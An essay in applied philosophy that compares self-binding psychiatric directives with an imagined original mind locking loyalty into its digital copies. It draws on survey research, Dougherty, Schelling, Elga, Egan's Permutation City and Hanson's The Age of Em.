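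The directive does not replace the ordinary criteria for compulsory care. The judge must still find that her disorder is making her behave in a way that leads to serious harm, that she will not accept care voluntarily, that nothing less burdensome would work, and that the care is proportionate and likely to help. Some people who use directives expect more from them. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 21 interviews with patients, professionals and a policy expert, reports on a psychiatrist whose patient had described warning signs that would appear before he met the criterion of serious harm. The psychiatrist hoped the directive would allow treatment when those signs appeared. Whether a judge would agree probably depends on how much risk already counts as harm.

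Few Dutch patients have a directive, partly because of the procedure. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), an article on the earlier rules, concluded that too much detailed regulation would get in the way of empowering patients. The government sent a draft reform out for advice in May 2025, according to *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the response from the president and procurator general of the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad). The draft would let a clinician begin the treatment named in a directive once the prosecutor had gone to court, without waiting for the ruling, according to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, which merges the draft into the existing Act.

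Dutch patients can also refuse treatment in advance, but *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that clinicians can override the refusal if the patient later meets the criteria for compulsory care. The teacher's earlier will therefore prevails more easily when she has asked for treatment than when she has refused it. Dutch law gives the earlier self's request special weight where granting it protects the patient. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, point out that one purpose for which a judge may authorise compulsory care is to restore the patient's mental health so that she regains as much of her autonomy as possible.

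The archive's arrangement has few of these safeguards. Six people besides the teacher are involved before anyone treats her against her will: the clinician, the medical director, the expert who assesses her, the independent psychiatrist, the prosecutor and the judge. On Monday the original asked some engineers to make the copies loyal, and they did. The teacher's directive expires, and her treatment is supposed to leave her able to decide for herself again, including about the directive. A copy with a locked loyalty can never revise the arrangement.

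### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an internet survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017. Over six weeks, 1,131 people (5.61 per cent) completed it or a parallel version for carers. After exclusions, 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder remained.

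Respondents read that some people think it is a good idea to write a "self-binding statement", which asks others to respect the writer's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. When asked whether they thought this was a good idea, 719 people (77 per cent) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 (13 per cent) chose the middle option, and 90 (10 per cent) said no.

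Of the 565 people who then gave usable reasons for their view, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour. This figure slightly overstates support, because only 31 per cent of the undecided gave reasons, compared with 64 per cent of supporters and 72 per cent of opponents. About a third of the 565 had been detained for treatment at least once, which means many of them knew what they were agreeing to.

Among the supporters, 411 (89 per cent) said that illness distorts their thinking. They mostly described a definite shift after which they could no longer make sound decisions about treatment. One wrote that in depression or mania "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as ensuring treatment (58 people) or gains in autonomy and empowerment (36). One person who had already given staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives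 back the power to me."

Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan. Twenty-six said that what they think when unwell is still valid, and 26 objected that overriding it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One person enjoyed being manic and felt productive, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Another feared what a controlling family might do with a permanent commitment. A third person would rather trust clinicians to treat the symptoms in front of them than "some guess made the previous year".

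The respondents may not be typical, and the question's opening words favour a yes. The question also did not mention force. van Melle and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same survey, the 69 per cent who favoured having a self-binding clause in their own directive. Still, the support is hard to dismiss, and Gergel and colleagues contrast it with the position of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which has called for the abolition of all involuntary treatment.

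Most supporters said they would let others overrule them because they expected to be thinking badly. That reason doesn't apply to the copy. If it concludes after a year that the foundation doesn't deserve its devotion, it may be thinking better than the original did on Monday, since it knows how the foundation behaves. Gergel and colleagues report that most respondents seemed to assume that nobody would use the directive until they had lost the capacity to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes stronger contracts that ethicists have discussed for use when the patient is probably still legally competent. A locked loyalty resembles these stronger contracts, and the survey provides no support for them.

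*Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. Someone who has been ill, been detained and recovered can compare the two states from experience. The original had never been devoted to the foundation, so it could not make that comparison. The nearest equivalent to the teacher's months of good health would be an interval in which engineers switched off the copy's devotion and asked whether it wanted the devotion back. This might be quite easy for a mind that runs as software, and the answer would come from the copy itself, but a loyalty with such intervals would no longer be locked.

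### Governing a life and staying oneself

The most common defence of Ulysses contracts appeals to sovereignty. The teacher is in charge of her life, including the weeks when she is ill. Most patients and professionals whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed named greater autonomy as the main benefit of a directive. One patient said that once an assessment begins, "I am stripped of everything", and that deciding beforehand lets the patient keep a little autonomy. This patient had ruled out admission to one institution because too many acquaintances worked or stayed there.

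That patient expected to end up in hospital sooner or later, and was choosing the terms. But no one would have made the copy devoted to the foundation if the original had not asked. If the copy is a new person, the original was not governing its own life when it asked. Even on theories of identity that say the copy is not a new person, the two lead separate lives from Tuesday, and only the copy has to live with the edit.

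The teacher's case differs from that of the original and its copy, even though patients themselves say that they become other people when they are ill. Her manic self and her recovered self share a bank account, a job and a body. If she spends her savings in May, she is poor in September. This gives her a direct stake in what she does while manic, whereas the original's stake in what the copy does is more like an employer's.

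van Willigenburg (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, rejects the appeal to sovereignty even for patients. On this view, a directive does not preserve a patient's control over herself. It keeps her life in line with her deepest concerns, the ones that make her who she is, and so protects her ability to be a self at all. It is easy to see the attraction of this, since a woman whom nurses are holding down is not managing very much. She may nevertheless be glad that they kept her from leaving her children for a stranger she met on a train.

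This defence transfers quite well to carried-over loyalty. Suppose the original loves the archive and instructs engineers to repair any fault that makes its copy indifferent to the recordings, even if the copy tells them not to bother. The love of the archive is as deep in the copy as in the original, so the repair would give the copy back something of its own. The instruction is a true Ulysses contract, leaving aside whether the original can sign one for the copy.

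The case from authenticity is much weaker for added loyalty. The original's deepest concerns did not include the foundation, so devotion to it cannot be what the original was protecting in the copy. If that devotion is now among the copy's deepest concerns, engineers put it there. An appeal to authenticity could then justify keeping the copy devoted, but it could equally justify keeping a person brainwashed.

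### Franklin-Hall's test and how to cheat it

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) asks why a person's later will should lack the authority that her earlier will had. He answers that she has the authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier will expresses, better than her later will does, the values that are still attributable to her at the later time.

Suppose that during an episode the teacher demands to leave hospital so that she can buy a racehorse. She still loves her children, and would say so if asked. The directive she signed in March has authority over her because it expresses that love better than her plan to buy the racehorse does. If she had changed in a lasting way and come to care only about racing, the values behind the directive might no longer be hers, and it would lose its authority. The test therefore respects the later self more than it first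 appears to, because it holds her only to values she still has.

Suppose the copy, after a year, refuses to delete a recording for the foundation. It is still devoted, because its devotion is locked. The original's decision on Monday that the copy should be devoted seems to express that devotion better than the copy's refusal does. So the original's decision passes the test, but it does so because the engineers gave the copy the value that now counts in the decision's favour.

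The test might block this result because Franklin-Hall refers to the values that "remain" attributable to the person, and a value can remain only if it was there before. The devotion to the foundation was not there on Monday. But the foundation could easily get round this by having the engineers add the devotion first, waking the copy, and asking the copy itself to sign the lock on Tuesday afternoon. The copy's will on Tuesday would then express a value that it already had and would go on having.

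A better way to block the result is to insist that engineering alone cannot make a value attributable to anyone. The test then becomes a historical theory, and we can't use it until we know which values the copy acquired in the right way. We had hoped the endorsement would help us decide that.

The test can even favor the copy over the original. Almost any theory would attribute the love of languages to the copy, and refusing to delete a recording expresses that love better than Monday's arrangement did. If that love is the value that matters, the copy's present will has more authority than the original's.

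### Why today's refusal usually wins

Outside psychiatry, people can normally take back their consent. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty imagines Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and has asked a friend to pierce his ear today, but this morning he lost his nerve. It would be wrong for the friend to pierce his ear, even though the friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and will later say that the piercing would have been fine.

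Dougherty defends the principle that, outside binding contracts, we have to respect someone's present dissent even if she consented earlier or will approve later, unless something else outweighs it. The dissent must be well formed, meaning she is in a suitable state of mind. The teacher's directive is compatible with this principle if mania makes her refusal ill formed.

A suitable state of mind is harder to define. Dougherty discusses a case by the philosopher Andy Egan in which the song of the "Subtle Sirens" leaves listeners perfectly calm and rational, and changes only what they want. Ulysses now prefers to stay and listen, and asks the crew to untie him. Dougherty thinks the crew would be kidnapping him if they refused. Most people he has asked disagree. In a show of hands at a conference, 27 philosophers thought the crew could keep him tied up and 10 thought they could not.

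The archive's case reverses this story. The engineers are the Sirens, since they gave a calm and rational mind a new preference. Ulysses' ropes protect what he wanted before he heard the song, whereas the lock protects what the copy wanted after the engineers' change. Anyone who voted with the 27 because they think a preference with an alien source deserves less respect has a reason to distrust the copy's devotion, although the original did ask for it.

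Dougherty also considers why present dissent should defeat past consent. He argues that autonomy cannot explain this, because Alfred would be governing himself just as much if his friend acted on last week's decision. He also rejects the explanation that a life divides into stages, each with its own moral standing, and that an earlier stage cannot consent for a later one. Jessica may get a fashionable tattoo today even though she will regret it in ten years, and Alfred must keep his promise to help someone move house even though an earlier stage made it.

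The stage view's explanation fails within one life, but it works well if the copy is a new person, because these objections then do not apply. Alfred cannot make promises for Bethany, another character in Dougherty's paper, because they are two people, and the original cannot make promises for the copy for the same reason. A copy that wakes up with a devotion the original arranged is like a stranger whom Jessica has had tattooed.

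Dougherty's own explanation is that people are better off under a rule that lets them withdraw consent than under one that makes consent as binding as a promise. He gives two main reasons. First, people learn things and make mistakes. For example, Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend he may enter Antonio's home whenever he likes, and soon afterwards they are bitter enemies. Second, a rule that allows withdrawal is easier to follow. A person can find out whether someone consents now by asking her, but he has to rely on memory to establish what she agreed to last month and on what conditions.

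Both reasons favour the copy. On Monday nobody knew what life with the devotion would be like, so the original was more likely than Antonio to make a mistake. Anyone who wants to know the copy's view can ask it. Dougherty allows that some contracts should be irrevocable, such as a lease, where the tenant relies heavily on the landlord's consent and the landlord has relatively little to lose. But he notes that people oppose indentured servitude, in which someone commits her own person far in advance. Unlike a landlord, the copy stands to lose control over what it cares about.

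A lock also differs from a directive in its effect on dissent. The teacher can still refuse, and a judge has to listen before anyone overrides her. If the engineers are thorough, the copy may never refuse, so nobody will have to override it. The foundation could then truthfully say that it had respected the copy's present will every day for years.

### Captain Ahab's leg

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that the law might do more to help people bind themselves, but he found the matter difficult. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) begins with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken off Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop, though he knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone. They ignore him, and later he bears them no grudge.

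American law, as Schelling described it, helps an earlier self much less than these sailors helped Ahab. People who check into a weight-loss camp cannot authorise the management to keep them there when they ask to leave. Dr. Jekyll can ask someone to lock him up, but that person has to let Mr. Hyde out when he wants to leave. A promise is enforceable only if it is made to someone else, because a person who promises himself never to smoke again can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. The army can hold a recruit who enlisted to get away from his bad habits, but only because the army has its own interest in the contract.

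The foundation has such an interest too, and for Schelling this would be a reason for caution. He is most impressed by the objection that people may be forced to make enforceable vows. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of prison if she agreed to sterilisation. He also imagines couples who can give up the right to divorce when they apply for a marriage licence, and asks who could believe that they did so voluntarily. Once a mind can lock its copies' loyalty, a foundation can require it to do so before paying for the machines, and an original that declines will seem to be hiding something.

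Schelling raises other difficulties. The wrong self may act first, as when Mr. Hyde binds Dr. Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Circumstances may also change. For example, someone who has sworn off tobacco may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. A commitment strong enough to keep someone from giving in to weakness will usually also keep him from changing course for good reasons.

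He also becomes less sure about Ahab. At first he thinks that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors. Then he notices that it is easy to be brave about this when nobody is about to burn him. He asks whether, if he and Ahab were both waiting for the iron, anyone would ignore his pleas for himself and then ask his advice about Ahab. And if someone hurts another person so that he may live, his gratitude does not show that they were right to do it.

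Schelling asked these questions to unsettle our confidence about a single person, but they fit the original's position almost exactly. The original approved the copy's devotion knowing that it would not have to feel that devotion itself. If the devotion turns out to be a burden to the copy, the original's thanks to the engineers will count for very little.

He also doubts that searching for the authentic self helps. If a patient begs at night to die and is relieved at noon that nobody listened, both selves may be authentic, and the question is how to be fair to them. The patient's two selves can hardly negotiate, because they are never present at the same time. The original and the copy, however, can discuss the foundation together from Tuesday onwards, and the original can offer to take on some of the work, or the devotion itself. The teacher has to decide in March because in May she will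 be in no state to discuss it, but the original has no such excuse for settling the matter permanently before the copy can speak.

### Lunch at Taco Hut

Some philosophers find it puzzling that people can follow a past decision and still govern themselves, even when they don't resist it. Nefsky and Tenenbaum's *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy* gives the example of a woman who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito at Taco Hut for lunch. At noon she walks over and orders it without reconsidering. Her lunchtime self may seem to be merely obeying her breakfast self. But if she reconsiders everything at noon, she can never really decide anything in advance.

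Several philosophers have tried to explain how a past decision can guide someone without manipulating her. David Velleman thinks the decision must give her later self a reason to carry it out. Sarah Paul suggests that the reason is to preserve a useful ability, since a person who ignores her own decisions will learn not to rely on them. Michael Bratman proposes that rationality requires someone to carry out an intention if she still thinks her grounds for it are good. Luca Ferrero holds that decisions give people reasons to leave certain considerations out of later deliberation.

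Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that on Velleman's and Paul's accounts, the woman orders the burrito partly for the sake of her autonomy or her ability to keep to decisions, although she had chosen it because it would be delicious. Giving someone a reason to act also doesn't always leave her free. If a man set up a machine to give a friend a painful shock every Tuesday that she failed to visit, she would have an excellent reason to visit, but he would be coercing her. Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer that there was never a puzzle, because the woman at noon is the woman who made the decision, so she is acting on her own intention.

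If the copy is a new person, this answer doesn't work, and there is reason to worry that the copy is carrying out someone else's orders. The worry need not be very serious when the loyalty is carried over from the original, because the copy then has the original's own reason for cataloguing and can see the point of it without relying on Monday's decision.

Added loyalty is more troubling, even if the original and the copy are the same agent. The original wanted a devoted copy so that the foundation would keep paying for the machines, but the copy serves the foundation out of devotion. The copy therefore acts for a different reason from the one behind the decision, which is what Nefsky and Tenenbaum found wrong with Velleman's and Paul's accounts. They quote Ferrero's description of manipulative self-control, in which people steer their later behaviour by "introducing features extraneous to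 the original merits of the case". A devotion that engineers installed to secure funding fits this description well.

### Ulysses' ropes and constitutions

Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, explains that people limit their own choices to protect themselves against passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time. They do this by removing options, making them more expensive or slower to obtain, or avoiding finding out about them. None of these methods changes what a person wants. Ulysses still longed for the Sirens while he was tied up, whereas a copy with a locked loyalty cannot stop wanting to be loyal.

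Elster once compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes, which a society uses to bind itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* he largely gave up the comparison, because he had come to think that the people who write constitutions are usually more interested in binding others. For example, a majority wants to bind its rivals, or one generation wants to bind the next.

Elster distinguishes binding oneself from binding others, and copying could do either. If the original asked the engineers to give it the same devotion as the copy, it would be binding itself too, much as people who write a constitution live under it for a while. This would at least show that it thought the burden bearable. But in the archive's case the original is exempt, so the added loyalty binds someone else, unless the copy is close enough to the original to count as the same person.

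People can still have good reason to obey a constitution they had no part in writing. The usual reasons are that its institutions work tolerably well, it applies to everyone, and later generations can amend it. Hardly anyone argues that the founders' signatures count as the consent of a citizen born two hundred years later. A copy could have similar reasons to remain loyal to the foundation, if the foundation treats it decently and the copy can end the arrangement. These reasons do not depend on the original's endorsement, and a locked copy lacks the second because it cannot end the arrangement.

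## A copy that wakes and refuses: what the original actually agreed to

The archive's copy wakes devoted to the foundation, and any doubts come later. Some fictional copies object within minutes of waking, although they remember the decision to make a copy as clearly as the original does. Their objections raise the question of what the original agreed to.

### Two refusals

In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), computers run detailed models of scanned human brains, called Copies. In the prologue, a Copy wakes in a simulated flat with the memories of Paul Durham, who is alive outside and needs a Copy of himself for his research. Durham has tried this four times before, and each Copy shut itself down within what felt to it like fifteen minutes. The fifth, called Paul, remembers being sure he was finally prepared, but his determination has vanished. He tries to shut himself down, which he does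 by putting on a simulated parachute and pulling its lever, but the lever comes off in his hand. Inside the pack he finds a note from Durham, who had decided after the scan that he was still too ambivalent. Durham could not afford another scan, so he found someone to disable the shutdown option.

"White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker, tells a similar story more briefly. A woman called Greta has a digital clone of herself, called a cookie, made to run her household. The cookie refuses, so Matt, who trains cookies for a living, makes six months pass for it in a few seconds, and it gives in.

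Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, values thought experiments about copied minds because they can reveal where plausible intuitions lead to very different conclusions. These stories do that, and we can follow both without difficulty, so it is at least coherent for a mind to remember freely choosing a life and to reject that life on waking. Paul describes his situation in two ways. He thinks that he knowingly did this to himself, and a few minutes later he shouts abuse at Durham as one man shouts at another. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, prefers the second description. If a machine replicates Bob, and both resulting men are conscious and regard themselves as continuing Bob's life, Kent finds it natural to say that there was one person and now there are two, and extremely strained to say that there is still one Bob with two bodies.

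Fiction can't show how often copies would refuse. In Egan's novel, fifteen per cent of Copies of the old and dying shut themselves down, as does every Copy of a young and healthy person, but Egan made these figures up. A story about a cookie that enjoyed running the house would have been just as coherent, though less dramatic. Stories also can't show that a copy would be conscious or that anyone could make one. Kent points out that a replica might have no mind, and that if consciousness depends on a brain's exact quantum state, the laws of physics rule out copying it.

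### Serving and being served

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he himself was the shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that this interests philosophers because Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

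Philosophers call such a belief *de se*, which is Latin for "about oneself". In another of Perry's examples, two hikers believe that a bear is attacking one of them, John. John curls into a ball, while his companion runs for help. They agree about what is happening, but only John can think, "The bear is attacking me." Desires can be *de se* too, such as the desire that I, whoever I am, get the last seat on the bus.

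Some philosophers, including Cappelen and Dever in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that first-person attitudes are special in this way. Perry has replied to them, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* argues that his reply also applies to others who share their view. But whatever the right theory is, the hikers behave differently, and an original and its copy may too.

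Suppose that on Monday the archive's original thought, "My copy will serve me." It was planning for someone else to serve. On Tuesday both minds agree that the copy is supposed to serve the original, but only the copy has to think, "I am supposed to serve him." The original never had to accept that thought about itself.

People adjust for this difference in conversation. If a man says, "My trousers are on fire," his listener understands that the speaker's trousers are burning, not his own. Copying a mind involves no such adjustment. The copy wakes with the thought exactly as the original had it, and until it finds out which mind it is, it may expect to be the one being served. Greta's cookie at first takes itself to be Greta. Paul briefly hopes that he is still flesh and blood, until he says a password and a menu appears in mid-air. To apply Monday's decision to itself, the copy has to change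 it to "I will serve the mind I came from", and nobody has ever agreed to that on their own behalf.

Durham made this mistake despite trying hard to avoid it. He told himself he was practising making do with somebody else's freedom, but Paul now sees that Durham's resolve came mostly from thinking about the man who would remain outside with nothing to fear. A more careful original could imagine every hour of the copy's life. It would then make a better decision, but it would still be deciding for someone else, like a father deciding whether to send his son to boarding school.

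Durham's decision to disable the exit is even further from being Paul's. Durham made it after the scan, so Paul does not remember it, and theories of identity that let two later minds share a decision made before the scan do not extend to this one. Paul remembers agreeing to a copy with a way out, and he would never have gone ahead without one. The same could happen at the archive if the original approved the copy's loyalty before the scan and had it locked afterwards. The copy would remember only the approval.

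### What an exact copy cares about

The discussion under Wei Dai's blog post *where do selfish values come from* includes a puzzle about egoists. Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two resulting minds will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that whichever mind chooses will give the other two units. But the mind that chooses is also an egoist, so it takes one unit for itself. The original egoist would therefore want to change its character before being copied.

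Another participant compares self-interest to an address in a computer's memory, which no longer leads to the same data if we move it to a different computer. Likewise, "look after me" means looking after the original when it is in the original's mind, and looking after the copy when it is in an exact copy's mind. Paul has been awake for only a few minutes when he begins to resent Durham for living in his flat, spending his money and sleeping with Elizabeth.

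A self-interested original that wants its copies to be loyal to it will therefore usually have to add the loyalty. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) makes a similar point about copies' attitudes to each other. If a mind creates two copies and cares equally about both, each copy probably won't care equally about both, so the original has a reason to alter them until they do. One exception is an original that already cares about every mind descended from it, because its copies would too. An exact copy of a kind person would also be kind to the original, but no more than to anyone else in the same position.

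Devotion to a cause is different because it does not depend on who has it. Someone in the same discussion mentions caring about the number of ducks in the pond near his childhood home, and a copy of him would care about the same ducks. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. The archive's copy likewise inherits a wish to see the recordings catalogued, and either mind could fulfil that wish by doing the work.

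Love for a particular person falls in between. Paul presumably still wants Elizabeth to be happy, and he and Durham can agree about that. But each also wants to be the one who is with her, which makes them rivals. In an early draft of "White Christmas", Greta's cookie watched Greta playing with her children and realised that it would never hug them again. The scene would have been so painful because the cookie's love for the children was an exact copy of Greta's.

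Even if a copy inherits the original's devotion to the archive, that devotion does not determine how much of its own life the copy will give up. The original weighs the archive against its own comfort, and an exact copy starts out weighing them the same way, except that the comfort is now the copy's. If the original has never given up its free time for the archive, it has no reason to expect that its copy will. Shulman's soldier is unusual because she was ready to die before anyone copied her.

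### "If I wake as the copy"

An original could resolve, "If I wake as the copy, I will serve," instead of deciding what its copy will do. Both minds can remember this resolution without having to restate it from a different point of view. The mind that finds it is the copy knows that the condition applies to it, and the original knows that it has nothing to do.

The original's resolution is serious only if the original thinks it might wake as the copy, because otherwise it is making a promise it never expects to have to keep.

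In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain who would easily make such a resolution. Dr. Evil plans to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon. His enemies tell him that they have made a duplicate of him, who is having exactly the same experiences in a replica of the station, and that they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Before hearing this, Dr. Evil might have thought he did not care what happened to any duplicates. Elga argues that once he has heard it, he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

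Suppose an original took that attitude before the copying, and treated itself as equally likely to wake as any of the resulting minds. In this reference's own example, with made-up numbers, the original gains 10 from the arrangement, however many copies there are, and each copy loses 4.

| Copies | Original's gain | Copies' total loss | Average for all the minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | +3 |
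| 2 | 10 | 8 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | −1.2 |

With one copy there are two minds, and the average outcome is (10 − 4) ÷ 2 = +3. With four copies there are five minds, and the average is (10 − 16) ÷ 5 = −1.2. A self-interested original that was equally likely to wake as any of them would accept one or two copies and refuse three or more. But an original that is sure to remain outside gains 10 however many copies it makes, so it has no selfish reason to prefer one copy to four.

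We can use this to ask on whose behalf the original agreed. If it would have accepted the arrangement without knowing which mind it would be, it took the copy's position into account and can say that it agreed partly on the copy's behalf. If it accepted four copies only because it knew it would not be one of them, it agreed only for itself. The copies may remember being enthusiastic about the plan, but it was attractive because the original would gain from it.

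An arrangement can pass this test and still be bad for the copy, which loses 4 even when the average is +3. If the original instead gains 10 for every copy it makes, then with 99 copies it gains 990, the copies lose 396 between them, and the average is +5.94, although 99 of the 100 minds are worse off. A mind that liked gambling might accept those odds, but most of us would want to know what the copies thought of the arrangement.

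### Is the original equally likely to be the copy?

Elga supports equal confidence with an argument about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Both men wake in states that neither can tell apart. Elga argues that Al's confidence in heads should be 10 per cent in each of three situations:

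1. when he has just woken up;
2. if he then learns that he is Al;
3. if he instead learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second and third situations each leave only one alternative to being Al after heads. Since the answer is 10 per cent both times, the two alternatives, being Al after tails and being the duplicate after tails, must be equally likely. Tails has a 90 per cent chance, so each has a 45 per cent chance. By the same figures, being Al after heads has a 5 per cent chance, so altogether he should be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

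The third situation is the controversial one. To defend his view of it, Elga imagines that only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. He argues that when Al wakes, his memories of being Al are no evidence that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate would have woken with the same memories. But someone who thinks Al may trust his memory of who he is will say that this argument assumes what Elga set out to prove.

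Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. A person betting on a fair coin faces a risk, because he knows the chances. A mind that doesn't know whether it is the original may instead be uncertain, and need not assign a probability to being the original. If so, we cannot treat +3 as a forecast.

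Undiscovered facts about identity might also change the calculation. Kent compares the question with fatherhood. Before people knew about DNA, they could reasonably think that if a woman had had several partners, her child's father was just whichever one acted as the father and was treated as such. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. Kent thinks science might likewise give us reason to identify a person with only one successor, even when two are functionally identical. An original that knew it would be that successor would have no chance of waking as the copy.

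Elga's principle applies only while the minds cannot tell which they are. A copy with added loyalty can tell as soon as it thinks about the foundation, because the original feels no loyalty to it. The principle also concerns what a mind should believe after the copying, but the original has to decide beforehand. At that point it knows that one mind will carry on and another will wake up devoted to the foundation, and that chance does not decide between them.

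Elga was uneasy about one consequence of his view. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all having his experiences and facing torture if they surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains and ought not to surrender, unless his enemies had made thousands more.

Still, the illustration works even if the assumption of equal likelihood is false. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice, the first child cuts fairly because she can't count on getting the bigger piece. Similarly, an original that knows which mind it will be can still assume equal likelihood to check whether it is being fair to its copies.

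### Has the copy broken its own resolution?

Durham could object that Paul is simply breaking his resolution. Durham had expected him to panic. Paul even remembers the sequence he had planned for, of panic, regret, analysis and acceptance, and observes that he is halfway through it. People make resolutions to get through moods like this. Someone who resolves in October to run every morning already knows that winter will be cold, so if they quit on the first cold day, it isn't because they have learned something new.

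If Durham decided only that his Copy would serve him, Paul has no resolution of his own to break. But even if Durham sincerely resolved to serve if he woke as the Copy, and that resolution is also Paul's, Paul may reconsider it for a good reason, as anyone may. The runner should not stop because it is cold, but she should stop if her doctor finds something wrong with her heart. Paul has made a discovery like the doctor's, that he felt brave because he was thinking about Durham's future and avoiding his own.

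Durham also had unusually good evidence that the resolution would fail, because four Copies with his own character had told him so. He dismissed them because he could not accept that they knew his mind better than he did, and he re-ran them hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings, looking for something that would stop them wanting to leave. If one had agreed to stay, it would have been hard to know whether it accepted the work or Durham had just found the right distraction.

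Paul's resolution was also conditional, since he expected to be able to end his life as a Copy if it became unbearable. Pulling the lever did not break the agreement he remembers making, but Durham had changed the terms.

Other copies would have a weaker case for refusing. The archive's original has done cataloguing for ten years and knows what it is like. Suppose it resolves to do an extra month of that work if it wakes as the copy, and would have accepted an even chance of being either mind. If the copy wakes, learns nothing new, and refuses because it would rather have the month off, we can fairly say it has broken its own resolution, at least on theories that treat the original's resolution as the copy's.

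It is also unclear who could hold a copy to its resolution. People can release themselves from resolutions, as Schelling's smoker does whenever he wants a cigarette. If Paul and Durham are one agent, Paul can presumably do the same, and if they are two, he never made the resolution. Durham's best reply is that the resolution was a pact between two later minds, which neither can cancel alone. But he prepared for the scan by taking comfort in being the one outside, so he hardly gave both parties equal weight.

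A copy that first refuses may later decide to help. Paul tells Durham that he will be a collaborator and an equal partner but not a guinea pig, and Durham agrees at once. A decision Paul makes now has an advantage over any he remembers making, because he is now the one who will have to do the work. However, he cannot leave or contact anyone else, and Durham controls the computer.

Greta's cookie is in a worse position. Robin Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* distinguishes peacefully accepting a deal from loyal devotion, and the cookie's surrender was not even peaceful acceptance. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent, and that minds able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. The cookie was able to consent and refused, and Matt then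 left it alone for six months before asking again.

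## A compliant worker who copies itself many times: brain emulations and digital minds

Greta's cookie gave in only after six months alone. An employer might find it easier to start with a mind that didn't object. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in some detail what an economy of copied workers could look like.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer, which he calls an em, short for emulation. An em has the same mental habits as the person scanned, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it exactly. But nobody in this scenario understands brains well enough to redesign them, and engineers can make only a limited set of small tweaks. An employer who wants devoted workers cannot have devotion written in, as the archive's original did, and so has to find somebody who is already devoted and copy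 that person.

Competition makes the choice of whom to copy very important. Hanson thinks that once engineers have scanned about a thousand people, nearly all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em, and most wages will go to copies of the thousand most productive people. He expects these people to be smart, gritty, conscientious and agreeable, and their copies to work perhaps twelve hours a day.

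### Copies that last an hour

In Hanson's scenario, copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur does one task, often in about an hour, then retires or ends. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, explains that "end" means die. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to run them on evenings and weekends. According to the book's website, most ems are temporary copies of this kind.

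The practice is worthwhile only if spurs cooperate, so an em that makes them must expect them to do the work. Hanson's ems are comfortable with the practice because they think of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and do not think of its end as a death.

Suppose an em called Ruth audits accounts and has made three spurs every working day for ten years. This morning's spurs remember about 2,500 such mornings, and in each memory Ruth made her spurs and then carried on with her own day. They remember none of the earlier spurs' hours. Ruth's calm about making spurs therefore comes entirely from mornings on which she was the one who carried on, and nobody who has been a spur to the end remains to decide whether to make more. Durham took similar comfort from being the man who would stay outside.

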